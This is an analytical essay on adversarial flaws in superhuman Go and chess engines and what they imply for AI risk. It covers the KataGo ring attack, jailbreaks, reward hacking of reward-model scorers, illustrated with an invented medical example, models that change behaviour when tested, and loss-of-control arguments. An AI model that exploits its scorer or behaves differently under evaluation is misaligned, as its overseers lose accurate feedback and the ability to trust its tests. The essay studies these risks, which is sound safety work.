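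A match in 2026 shows that such a gap need not hold an engine back much in other games. Lantz's *Go lives* describes how Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, and the organisers had turned down some of the features that help KataGo play handicap games. Pelrine, an amateur, had given a similar engine a nine-stone head start and won.

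Nate Morse, the Go teacher Lantz interviewed, thought that Shin worked out sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, while KataGo was much better at judging which of the resulting positions were good. This is one teacher's opinion of three games, but it fits the suggestion that engines are strongest where intuition is enough and weaker where a position requires exact reasoning. It also means that a program can lack an elementary skill and still be so good at everything else that the best human needs a head start. The ring attack is therefore not evidence that KataGo is a mediocre player.

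### Flaws as a means of defence

If an amateur can beat a superhuman Go program, people might also be able to defeat a dangerous AI system that is more capable than they are. One of Kosoy's readers suggested that even the first superintelligent system would probably have several similar weaknesses. People could save these as a "third-line-defence" and use them if the system stopped accepting correction and other precautions had failed.

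Developers would be well placed to look for these flaws. They have the weights of their own systems, whereas the Go attackers did not use KataGo's weights, and they can freeze a copy and test it as often as they like. A system may also detect such an attack too late to defend itself, as KataGo usually did.

But the attackers could easily measure success, because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss. According to Waters, their program played more than a million games against KataGo. Nobody can rehearse a real struggle for control of an AI system a million times, and success in a simulation might not carry over.

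Exploits can also stop working, as the original ring attack did after KataGo trained on ring positions. A developer who relied on a hidden weakness would have to leave it unrepaired and check that it survived each round of training. Anyone else who discovered it could use it too, including criminals who wanted to turn the system against its users.

A known exploit might therefore somewhat reduce the danger of losing control of an AI, while increasing misuse. The argument is strongest for a weakness that only the developer can trigger. The Go exploit was not such a weakness, because anyone with the necessary skill could learn it from published games.

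### What has happened since 2023

If the flaws in Go engines were a sign that deep learning had nearly reached its limits, later systems should have struggled with the hardest intellectual work. Mathematics is a good test because experts had agreed for decades on which problems were hard, and because a computer can check the answers.

In the summer of 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fortune (2026) reported both this result and Claude Fable 5's solution of the Jacobian conjecture. In September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and in October it released hundreds of further results.

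On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who had worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that many consider the most important problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

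Progress has not been confined to mathematics. The strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Exploitable flaws have persisted as AI systems have become more capable. The latest version of KataGo that researchers have attacked still lost most of its games when its opponent built a larger ring of stones, and Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, the model that solved the Jacobian conjecture. A system can evidently have serious weaknesses and still do work that experts had expected to be years away. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as noting that only a week before the proof appeared, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

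#### Marcus's reply

Marcus has followed these results closely and still thinks people overestimate how general they are. After OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had said almost nothing about its methods or how often they failed. He wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have "no generality whatsoever".

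The Riemann proof impressed Marcus more. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that Claude could not have found it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable.

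The point about human guidance matters a good deal for loss of control, which depends on what a system can do without people. Misuse is less affected because a person is already directing the system, though few criminals will have Alpöge's talent.

The point about Lean helps explain how such capable systems can still be so unreliable. A checker rejects every invalid step, so a model can make many mistakes and still produce a correct proof. Without such a check, the mistakes may go unnoticed. Marcus therefore expects much less progress outside mathematics. Yudkowsky agrees that the methods work best where people can test the results, but thinks this is true of a great deal of work, including making AI better. They disagree mainly about how much important work has results that a computer can check easily. The success in software suggests that mathematics is not the only case.

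Both sides have used the same historical comparison. Marcus compared the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. Two months earlier, according to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," meaning that it would change how people think about machine intelligence.

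De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. This may be a fair complaint about what mathematicians have gained, but it gives no reason to think the systems are less able to produce results, so it offers little reassurance about their danger.

#### What survives of the argument

Kosoy's claim that deep learning lacked something important in 2023 may still be right. AI companies have since changed their methods and disclosed little about them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from scale and how much from new ideas. But if something essential was missing, developers supplied enough of it within four years to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Either way, a person who became less worried about AI in 2023 because an amateur could beat KataGo would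 have greatly underestimated what AI could soon do.

Marcus's original observation, that excellent performance in familiar situations still does not guarantee good performance in strange ones, has held up better. The repeated defeats of repaired Go engines support it more strongly than Pelrine's first win did. Marcus has made the same criticism of language models. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, a post from April 2026, he repeated his warning that a model may solve an easy version of a puzzle and mislead people into thinking it has found a general method. He favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, and the Riemann proof's reliance on Lean gives that position some support.

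Neither Marcus nor Russell has concluded that these weaknesses make AI safer. At an event in December 2025, Marcus said that the problem with language models is that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Russell gave a broader warning in June 2026, saying that humanity is losing control of AI and that the danger is existential, according to a summary of his remarks in the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

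## The view that flaws show unverified competence to be hazardous

FAR.AI, Gleave's nonprofit research group, took the ring attack as a warning. It argues that people decide whether to trust a machine by how well it usually performs. If the machine usually outperforms experts, people give it important work, including work in which a rare failure would be very damaging. But good average performance doesn't rule out such a failure, and the weakness may stay hidden until someone looks for it.

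On this view KataGo's flaw is worrying because the engine is so good.

### Why good average results leave the worst case open

Ordinary testing can show that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* on a randomly chosen task, the chance that it passes *n* such tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

This is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*, so someone who has seen 10,000 tests without a failure can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That holds only for tasks that arise in the same way as the tests did. The bound doesn't apply when an opponent picks the tasks, and it gives less assurance than it seems to if conditions change after testing.

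In 2023, Gleave and colleagues thought it was unwise for the time being to use AI where somebody has a motive to attack it, as in automated trading. Where a failure could hurt people but nobody is trying to cause one, they asked for "serious caution", because the conditions in which a system is used inevitably differ from those in which it was trained.

The Go result supports the advice about attackers much better than the advice about accidents. It shows that a determined attacker can find a disastrous weakness in a very strong system. But the adversary had to steer its games towards large rings, which seldom matter in ordinary play, so the result is weak evidence about how often such a system fails when nobody is attacking it.

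It did remove one source of hope. Researchers had known for about a decade that adding static too faint for people to notice can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture. Many expected weaknesses of this kind to disappear once systems became as capable as people. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that the team chose Go because they expected its engines to be unusually hard to exploit. Go engines are built to withstand an opponent, and KataGo also looks ahead before it moves. Tseng and colleagues add that playing Go well doesn't conflict with playing it robustly. In image recognition, however, making a program harder to fool usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

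FAR.AI said in 2023 that language models, the most general systems available, could also be exploited, even after developers had trained them against attacks. This was its response to the objection that systems with broader training might not have such gaps.

Gleave told Scientific American in 2024 that he had "definitely wrestled with" whether to keep calling the engines superhuman. The team's compromise, "typically superhuman", would also be useful outside Go. If a hospital learns that a program is typically better than a radiologist, it still has to ask how the program handles an unusual scan.

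In the same article, Gleave predicted that if nobody could solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there was "little prospect" of soon fixing similar problems such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often, though still at a relatively high rate. Many leading models resisted most of the well-known tricks, but people kept finding new ones. In tests for FAR.AI's own *AI Security Leaderboard* later that year, some systems resisted the kinds of jailbreak used, while others had numerous vulnerabilities. Gleave was too pessimistic about reducing the problem, but so far nobody has eliminated it, as he predicted.

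### When one AI system supervises another

FAR.AI worries most about flaws in systems that help to train or check other systems. People cannot read every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers collect a sample of human ratings and train a second system, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then rates the chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to raise its scores.

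The argument from there has four steps:

1. The scorer is a neural network, so it probably has blind spots, meaning bad answers that it rates highly.
2. Training moves the chatbot towards whatever raises the score. It takes no account of what people would have thought of an answer they never saw.
3. If an answer in a blind spot scores higher than a good answer, training makes it more common.
4. The chatbot ends up exploiting the scorer, although nobody planned this and the chatbot need not have any intention to deceive.

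Researchers call this reward hacking. The chatbot is in much the same position as the adversarial policy that beat KataGo.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a company trains a model to answer medical questions, using a scorer that marks each answer out of ten. The scorer nearly always agrees with doctors, who would give the model's usual answers an 8. But it gives a 10 to wrong answers that cite made-up references in a certain style, where doctors would give a 2. Before training, one in 10,000 of the model's answers is like this. If the company checks 1,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that it will find none of them, so it would probably conclude that its scorer is reliable.

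Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the higher-scoring kind of answer. After *n* rounds, the odds are 2^*n* to 9,999.

| Rounds of training | Answers with made-up references | Scorer's average mark | Doctors' average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 14 | 62% | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 99% | 10.0 | 2.1 |

The company sees its main measure improve throughout, while the answers get worse. The flaw was rare enough to be missed in the initial check, but that rarity does very little to stop training from reinforcing it. If only one answer in a million had been of this kind, the same decline would have taken about seven more rounds. Real training is less regular than this example, and it cannot reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

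Developers have encountered this problem in practice. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, reward models can give high scores to gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour. Human judges have blind spots too, and one robot learned in training to look as if it were grasping an object without doing so. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a study in which training a model to win people's approval made its mistakes on especially difficult questions harder to spot, but did not make its answers more accurate.

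The risk depends on the kind of supervision. FAR.AI's researchers rated the common methods by how capable the supervised system would be of exploiting its supervisor and how strongly training would push it to do so. They rated the risk highest where the supervisor's verdict directly drives training, and lower for systems that learn by imitating people and for tools that only inspect a finished model. These ratings are the team's judgement, not measurements. Even a final inspection can end up influencing training, because a company whose expensive model fails will probably adjust the training and try again. Each new attempt could produce a model that passes the inspection but still has the fault.

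A good reply to the argument is that developers can update the scorer by collecting new human ratings as the model changes. In the medical example, a doctor who read a hundred answers after the tenth round would find about nine bad ones, and the company could correct the scorer before bad answers became dominant. Blind spots would then make training more expensive without doing lasting harm.

FAR.AI's researchers accept that correction helps but doubt that it will always be enough. A model may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, and people cannot correct an error that also fools them. The argument is therefore weakest for everyday answers that a person can easily check and stronger for work too long or difficult for people to judge, which is also where developers have most reason to let one AI system supervise another.

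### How the argument has reached policy

The Go result reached the US Senate within months. On 25 July 2023, Stuart Russell appeared before a subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, says he wants the hearing to help write "real laws, enforceable laws".

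In his written testimony, given in full in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) told the senators that Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human could lose to "an average human player" who adopted an unusual but legal style. He concluded that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory". "Average" was an exaggeration, since Pelrine is a strong amateur, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

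Russell wanted AI companies, like the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power plants, to have to show that a system met specified safety criteria before selling it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." He also proposed removing a system from the market immediately if it copied itself or broke into other computers.

These proposals fit FAR.AI's argument because, under them, impressive performance would not count as proof of safety. But the Go passage is a small part of a long document. Russell's case for regulation rests mainly on the claim that nobody understands how large neural networks work internally or what goals they may have picked up from imitating people, so a senator could have accepted his case without considering Go.

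Russell also did not think the limits of existing systems gave anyone much time. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AGI. But he then reminded the senators that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard read the remark the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written to inform governments without recommending policies, describes a pattern in language models much like the one seen in attempts to repair KataGo. Developers train a model to resist known attacks, but this training needs specific examples, so attackers look for new attacks. The report calls this a "cat and mouse" game. In one project, members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

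Because single safeguards keep failing, the report says that preventing some harms may require several at once, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. It adds that policymakers have little evidence of how well any of these work in practice, partly because companies differ widely in how much they disclose. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma", since governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

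The concern about supervisors is now a research priority in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Gleave was among its more than one hundred contributors from 13 countries, and Russell sat on the steering committee. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations, and the document warns that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. It therefore calls for research into whether AI supervisors are trustworthy.

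Casper and colleagues also report that some models can now tell when somebody is testing them and change their behaviour accordingly. This weakens the evidence from good test results, a problem that did not arise with Go engines such as KataGo, which played the same way whether or not anyone was evaluating it.

FAR.AI has tried to turn its view into a standard that companies can meet. Its leaderboard includes a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" and covers chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as cyberattacks. Developers have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, so FAR.AI reasons that a company whose safeguards fail in these areas probably has weak ones elsewhere.

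### Whether unknown faults are a reason to hold back

Every large piece of software has undiscovered faults, and few people think that is a reason to give up computers. FAR.AI's researchers accept the comparison between software and AI but think it supports their view. Software has become more secure over time, and most attackers can no longer find a way to take over a major operating system remotely. By contrast, the researchers wrote in 2023 that exploiting a machine-learning system was "often alarmingly easy".

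Russell's testimony suggests another difference. Engineers build aircraft and power plants from parts they understand, so they can usually predict how a change will affect safety. Developers of deep learning systems adjust billions of numbers by trial and error, and they can't understand the resulting system in the same way. This makes an unknown fault harder to find by examining the design, though it doesn't prove that an AI system is more dangerous than an aircraft.

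Engineers also cope with unknown faults by adding independent backups, and AI developers hope to do the same. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* illustrates the idea with slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. How well this works depends on where the holes are. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets through:

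10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through and the extra safeguards add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for methods of keeping AI systems from causing harm, each of which may fail under some conditions. The Go engines give some reason for concern because they shared the ring weakness, so using a second engine to check the first would not have helped.

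Another objection is that a flaw that appears only in rare situations may never matter. FAR.AI's researchers partly agree. They would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By that standard, a lost game of Go is harmless in itself. They would also tolerate lesser exploits, such as one that gets an attacker 10% more in a trade.

Rarity is also less reassuring for a system that many people use. A single doctor would probably never make a mistake that occurs in one decision out of a million, but a system that made a hundred million decisions a day would make it about a hundred times daily. Every copy of the system would make the mistake in the same circumstances, which an attacker might create on purpose. The objection is strongest where a system makes few decisions, where little depends on them, or where a person checks the result.

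### Whether anyone can verify a general system

The demand for verification may be impossible to meet. Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a program can examine every possible continuation, and a programmer can prove that the program never loses. Go is far too large for this, and the real world has no fixed list of legal moves.

In image recognition, even partial guarantees come with lower accuracy. Some methods can prove that a program will label a picture correctly however an attacker alters it, provided the total change stays below a set size. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the best ordinary program at the time labelled 91% of unaltered pictures correctly on a standard test. A leading method with a guarantee could certify correct labels for about 78% of pictures against extremely small changes. For changes three times as large, which people still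 could not see, the figure fell to 55%, below the 62% that a program from 2012 had scored on unaltered pictures. The guarantee also covered only one kind of attack, and a real attacker might use another, such as rotating the picture.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar judgement about the tools for verifying today's models. These tools can give more confidence than ordinary testing, but they depend on assumptions, and systems built to allow such checks rarely perform as well as others. Russell admitted to the Senate that nobody knew how to write a template for AI that would reasonably guarantee safety, like those regulators have for standard nuclear reactors. He hoped that basic rules would push companies towards "provably safe" systems in the long run.

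FAR.AI's researchers were not optimistic either. In March 2023 they gave a 20% chance that someone would make AI systems robust before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that this would happen only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. They also considered a more comforting possibility, close to Kosoy's view of the Go result, that exploitable systems might offer only a "facsimile of intelligence". Transformative AI would then be decades away, and many of the flaws might disappear by the time it arrived. They found this plausible but were deeply uncertain. This possibility has become harder to believe since exploitable systems solved famous problems in mathematics.

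If full verification is impossible, a strict rule against unverified systems amounts to a ban on general AI. Russell accepted that consequence, but most governments and companies would not. A weaker rule could accept careful testing and a reasoned case without a proof, since Casper and colleagues define verification as giving "justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. That rule would be workable, but it would also let through flaws like those that went unnoticed in KataGo for years.

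FAR.AI's preferred answer is to develop training methods that still produce a safe system when the AI supervisors have blind spots. These methods could, for example, limit how much a model can learn about its supervisor or how strongly training pushes it to find the supervisor's weaknesses. FAR.AI favoured this approach because few people were working on it, whereas a decade of trying to make the systems themselves robust had brought only modest progress. In 2023 the approach was still mostly a proposal.

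## The view that flaws say little about how dangerous AI is

Kosoy and FAR.AI drew opposite conclusions from the ring attack, but both thought it was important evidence about the danger of AI. Others think it should hardly change anyone's estimate of that danger. They argue that a system can do great harm even if a specially trained opponent can beat it, that people might be just as easy to exploit under the same conditions, and that reports of such results tend to exaggerate.

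### Harm without robustness

In the discussion below *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, one commenter disagreed with Kosoy, arguing that an AI system could take over the world without being robust to every trick. The Go attackers had a frozen copy of the system and unlimited rematches. People in a conflict with a dangerous AI system might have neither, and they couldn't use a weakness they hadn't found.

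Suppose *h* is the chance that a system causes a catastrophe if nobody can exploit it, and *e* is the chance that people find a working exploit and use it in time. Then

chance of catastrophe = *h* × (1 − *e*)

If *h* is 20%, the result is 19% when *e* is 5% and 2% when *e* is 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the mere existence of a flaw matters so little on this view. Almost every complex system has flaws, so what matters is how soon people could find one and whether it would keep working.

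Kosoy answered that the flaw is probably a sign of wider weakness, which is a claim about *h* rather than *e*. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a blind spot in one skill predicts blind spots in others. AI's later success in mathematics suggests that such a blind spot is a poor guide to how well a system can do hard intellectual work. AI is less certain to succeed at outmanoeuvring people, because people who resist can look for the system's weak spots, which does not happen when it proves a theorem.

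### Whether people are just as exploitable

The Go attackers could find out what KataGo would play in millions of positions of their choosing. A human champion's opponents can study past games, but they cannot test the champion in this way. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes three levels of access to a system. An attacker with black-box access has only a general idea of how the system works, one with grey-box access can also query it, and one with white-box access can read its weights and code. The Go attackers had grey-box access.

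Kosoy's critics said that even this limited access had revealed many ways of fooling people, including confidence tricks, illusions and the preparation that chess players do before a game. Optical illusions are a good example because they keep working on people who know about them. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but that person can act on the measurement. KataGo's search should correct its network's initial evaluations in a similar way. It did so for the 2022 attack, which relied on a scoring technicality, but was much less successful against the ring attack.

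Chess preparation is closer to what Pelrine did. A player might use a computer to find a surprising reply to an opening the opponent likes. One reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought that a champion who kept playing such an opening would probably have an answer ready, but might not want to reveal it in an unimportant game. Such preparation usually works in only one opening, and the player still has to be strong enough to win the rest of the game. By contrast, the ring attack works from many positions and usually decides the game.

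Wu notes that large rings are so rare in top human play that a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news. Professionals, like KataGo, therefore see few examples, yet even a novice can learn to handle the positions that fool KataGo. This supports those who doubt that a person could learn such a trick against a Go professional. People may have other weaknesses that nobody has been able to search for, but they don't seem to share this one.

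The view doesn't depend on people being as exploitable as KataGo, so it can stand even if Kosoy is right that a champion is much harder to fool than an engine. People fall for frauds and illusions, yet they have started wars and run criminal organisations, so someone who can be fooled can evidently still do great harm.

### Disputes over how the Go result was described

#### The scoring technicality

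The first attack, which won because KataGo passed too early, caused the longest argument. In the LessWrong thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a reader who plays a lot of Go called the result "very suspicious". The reader thought KataGo was playing to win under one set of rules while the researchers scored the game under another.

Someone replied that KataGo avoids the mistake when it searches further ahead. More search would not help a program that had the wrong rules, so the rules could not be the whole explanation. The Go player agreed and withdrew the claim. Another commenter had said that the attack worked only because the researchers changed the rules KataGo trained under. The commenter then looked up the exact definition, found that the difference did not affect these games, and added a note saying "the authors are right, I am wrong". The person who had joked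 about congratulating KataGo for playing as its users would want also added a correction that the situation was less clear than it had first seemed.

The commenter gjm knew the rules well but questioned whether KataGo had learned the technicality. Wang said in *All of Tony Wang's Comments + Replies* that KataGo had been "trained to be aware of" it, because the network learns from KataGo's own searches, which avoid the fatal pass. In gjm's view, training could have taught the network this in principle, but positions where the technicality matters might have been too rare for it to learn. Wu later gave a similar explanation for the ring weakness.

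To illustrate the point, gjm imagined a road strewn with realistic models of children, where one in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver acting on instinct might eventually hit a real child, while an alert driver would notice that something was wrong and slow down. Driving schools could prepare everyone for such a road, but their students might then drive too slowly on other roads or miss more common hazards. Similarly, gjm thought protecting KataGo's network from the attack would make it weaker in general or more annoying to play against.

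KataGo has continued to get stronger while training on ring positions, so learning to resist the ring attack did little harm to its overall play, but making it resist every possible attack might do much more.

In a Reddit thread that xutw21 started under the same title, critics objected that the researchers had attacked only one component of KataGo, its network. KataGo normally searches before it moves, and one critic thought it was misleading to break the network in isolation and then draw conclusions about very different systems. Gleave answered that some systems don't have search to protect them. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, were networks that acted without search. Gleave conceded that KataGo's network might be vulnerable because its makers had designed it to work with search.

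The critics were right that the 2022 result mattered little to people who used KataGo normally. But one critic had also predicted that the researchers' approach would be hard to improve, while Wang had said early results pointed to a more general weakness. The ring attack soon proved Wang right.

#### "Un-solved" Go

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, and its web address still contains that title. Readers objected that a game is "solved" only when somebody has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody has done for full-sized Go or for chess. One reader suggested asking anyone who says that chess is solved whether it is a draw or a win for White.

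The writer replied that people who work on AI often call a game "solved" to mean that programs play it better than any human. Enough readers disagreed that the writer changed the title. The new title has a similar problem, which Gleave's phrase "typically superhuman" avoids.

The writer had also made mistakes about the attack itself and described them in the post. When they first heard of it, they thought the adversary was a strong Go player that could do things no human could.

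#### The claim that other engines were safe

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who posts as LawrenceC, was one of those who objected to the title. He thought the title gave too little weight to how much computing power it took to find the attack. He also thought the attack did not work against other engines, which would make the flaw specific to one program.

After Wang replied with the results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, LawrenceC wrote, "I retract my comment about other engines." He added that he should have remembered the research on image recognition, where a picture that fools one network often fools others. He did not retract his complaint about the word "solved". Another reader later repeated the claim that only KataGo was vulnerable, and somebody corrected it.

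Gleave and colleagues also went beyond what they had shown when they wrote that two teams had found "two distinct exploits against distinct AI programs", which they considered strong evidence that the engines' shared training method was vulnerable. A reader asked how they knew that the exploits were distinct, since the other team's paper barely discussed Go and did not describe its exploit. If both teams had found the same weakness, their results would still suggest a shared cause but would not show that these engines have many different weaknesses.

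Press reports made the attack sound easier than it was. Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023) repeated Pelrine's opinion that an intermediate player could use the method, though the explanation on LessWrong expressed doubt that its readers could. The Slashdot report mentioned that a computer had suggested the tactics, but its headline credited a human.

These disputes are a good reason to wait before reacting to a newly reported flaw, but they don't show that the evidence is always weaker than it first appears. Corrections made the 2022 attack seem less important and the ring attack more so, because the ring attack turned out to work on other engines and still worked after attempts to fix the flaw.

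### Which dangers require robustness

The view is most convincing for misuse. A person who uses an AI system to break into a computer network can choose the tasks, discard bad answers and try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A system that usually fails can therefore still be very useful to a criminal who can recognise a success. The network's defenders rarely know which system the attacker is using and have little chance to train against it. The calculation overstates the danger if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, or if the system fails in the same way every time. Otherwise, we can infer little about how much damage a system could help someone do from evidence that a specially trained opponent could beat it.

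The view is much weaker for accidents. They don't require robustness either, but a lack of robustness causes them, so a flaw that turns up in ordinary use should change an estimate of accident danger a good deal. If a medical program repeatedly misreads a certain kind of scan, for example, that is direct evidence that it will harm patients whose doctors trust it. The ring weakness is poor evidence of accident danger because it rarely arises by chance.

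Robustness matters most for loss of control. A system that acted for months without human help, against people who were trying to stop it, could not rely on anyone to discard its mistakes. If it had to complete 500 steps in a row and had a 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing them all would be

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

Its opponents would also look for situations that it handled badly, so its average success rate would overstate its chances. A discovered flaw should therefore reduce this danger somewhat, especially if it shows that people can find such weaknesses quickly. A system that had to overcome sustained resistance would need to withstand many tricks, although the commenter was right to tell Kosoy that a takeover would not require robustness to every one.

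This reassurance has limits. The calculation assumes that a single mistake is fatal, but a capable system might notice its mistakes and recover from them. It might also need access to something important for only a short time, or have people working for it. Its opponents might have only black-box access to it, unless its developer had kept a copy to test.

### Concepts that are almost right

The ring attack may also be evidence about loss of control for a reason unrelated to winning a conflict. Some alignment researchers hope that AI systems will naturally learn the same concepts as people, which would make it easier to give the systems the goals people intend. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, certain concepts are so useful for describing the world that very different learners will arrive at them.

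Liberties and living groups looked like obvious examples in Go. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its writer had been "utterly certain" that engines would learn them robustly, and it treats the ring attack as evidence against the hypothesis. A reader agreed, arguing that KataGo had learned a concept that matched the real one almost everywhere in normal play, and that an opponent could exploit the small difference to win. An AI system might likewise learn a concept of harm that matches people's in familiar situations but differs in strange ones.

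Wu's theory of double counting offers a possible reason. A running total of liberties is less elegant than the true number but easier to compute, and the two rarely differ in ordinary games. On this account, a learner may still learn the human concept when its experience distinguishes that concept from similar ones. Another commenter first asserted that natural abstractions are real but hard to find, then became uncertain during the exchange and reversed their vote on their own comment.

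The writer said it "wouldn't be so bad" if KataGo's concepts had one or two errors that further training could remove, but it would be "very worrying" if researchers could always train a new adversary with a new exploit. When Tseng and colleagues tested repairs, the results were closer to the second case, although most of the later exploits were variations on the ring and may come from a single error.

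The same flaw is therefore a reason both to lower and to raise an estimate of the risk of losing control. It suggests that people may be able to defeat a system that resists them, but also that a system may have learned something slightly different from what its developers intended. Someone who gives these two considerations similar weight will keep roughly the same estimate, as the view recommends, even though neither is negligible.

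## Chess engines: whether known flaws last and whether they limit strength

Chess provides a longer record of known flaws than Go, where researchers have spent only a few years trying to repair the ring weakness. Strong players were already looking for ways to trick chess programs in the 1990s, and some of the weaknesses they found can be tracked over decades of development.

### What a chess engine can miss

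A traditional chess engine works through possible moves and replies to a certain depth, scores each position it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. They express scores in pawns, so +1.5 means White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half.

The search has to stop somewhere, and nothing after the last ply affects the score. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist, named this the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose an engine searches ten plies ahead and its bishop is trapped, so that the opponent will capture it on the tenth. The engine may find that it can first give away a pawn in a way that forces a reply, which delays the loss of the bishop to the twelfth ply, beyond the search. The score now shows the loss of a pawn instead of a bishop, so the engine gives up the pawn and later loses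 the bishop as well.

Engines reduce the problem by searching further in unstable positions, such as the middle of an exchange of pieces, and faster computers push the horizon back. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes how the effect led world champion Vladimir Kramnik to lose the eighth game of his 2004 title match against Peter Leko. Kramnik had prepared a line that an engine scored as winning for him, but Leko let an engine calculate for longer and found that his own attack would win. Today's engines solve that position easily.

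Errors about fortresses are harder to fix by searching deeper. A fortress is a position in which one side has much less material but cannot lose, because the opponent's pieces have no way in. An engine that mostly counts material scores it as a win for the side with more, but the game is a draw, since either player can claim one after fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move. To see this by calculation alone, an engine might have to look ahead through all 100 of those individual moves, or plies. For *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues interviewed four titled players, and those who named a minimum search depth for serious work put it at around 25 or 30 plies.

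A person can often recognize a fortress without calculating, by checking whether the attacker has any way through, but people misjudge fortresses too. In *Man and machine*, McShane (2025) describes a 1970 game in which Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight. His opponent, playing White, took it immediately and could never break through, although later analysis found that White could have won by waiting.

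### Kasparov against X3D Fritz, 2003

On 16 November 2003, Garry Kasparov, the world's top-ranked player, played the program X3D Fritz in New York in the third game of a four-game match. He had drawn the first and lost the second. Kasparov closed the position with a pawn move on his sixth turn, and a wall of pawns soon left Fritz's pieces with few useful moves. According to Dawn's *Kasparov outwits computer* (2003), he was winning after only 16 moves.

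Fritz's only chance was to advance its pawns on the other side of the board, but it never did. The Washington Times (2003) noted that it moved a bishop forward and then straight back, and explained that the right plan lay further ahead than it could calculate. Fritz's operators resigned on move 45, although ChessBase, a chess software company, reported that the program still evaluated its position as only about a pawn and a half behind. The winning line in ChessBase's notes runs for 16 plies and stops before Kasparov's extra pawn becomes a queen, so a fixed-depth search could easily miss the danger.

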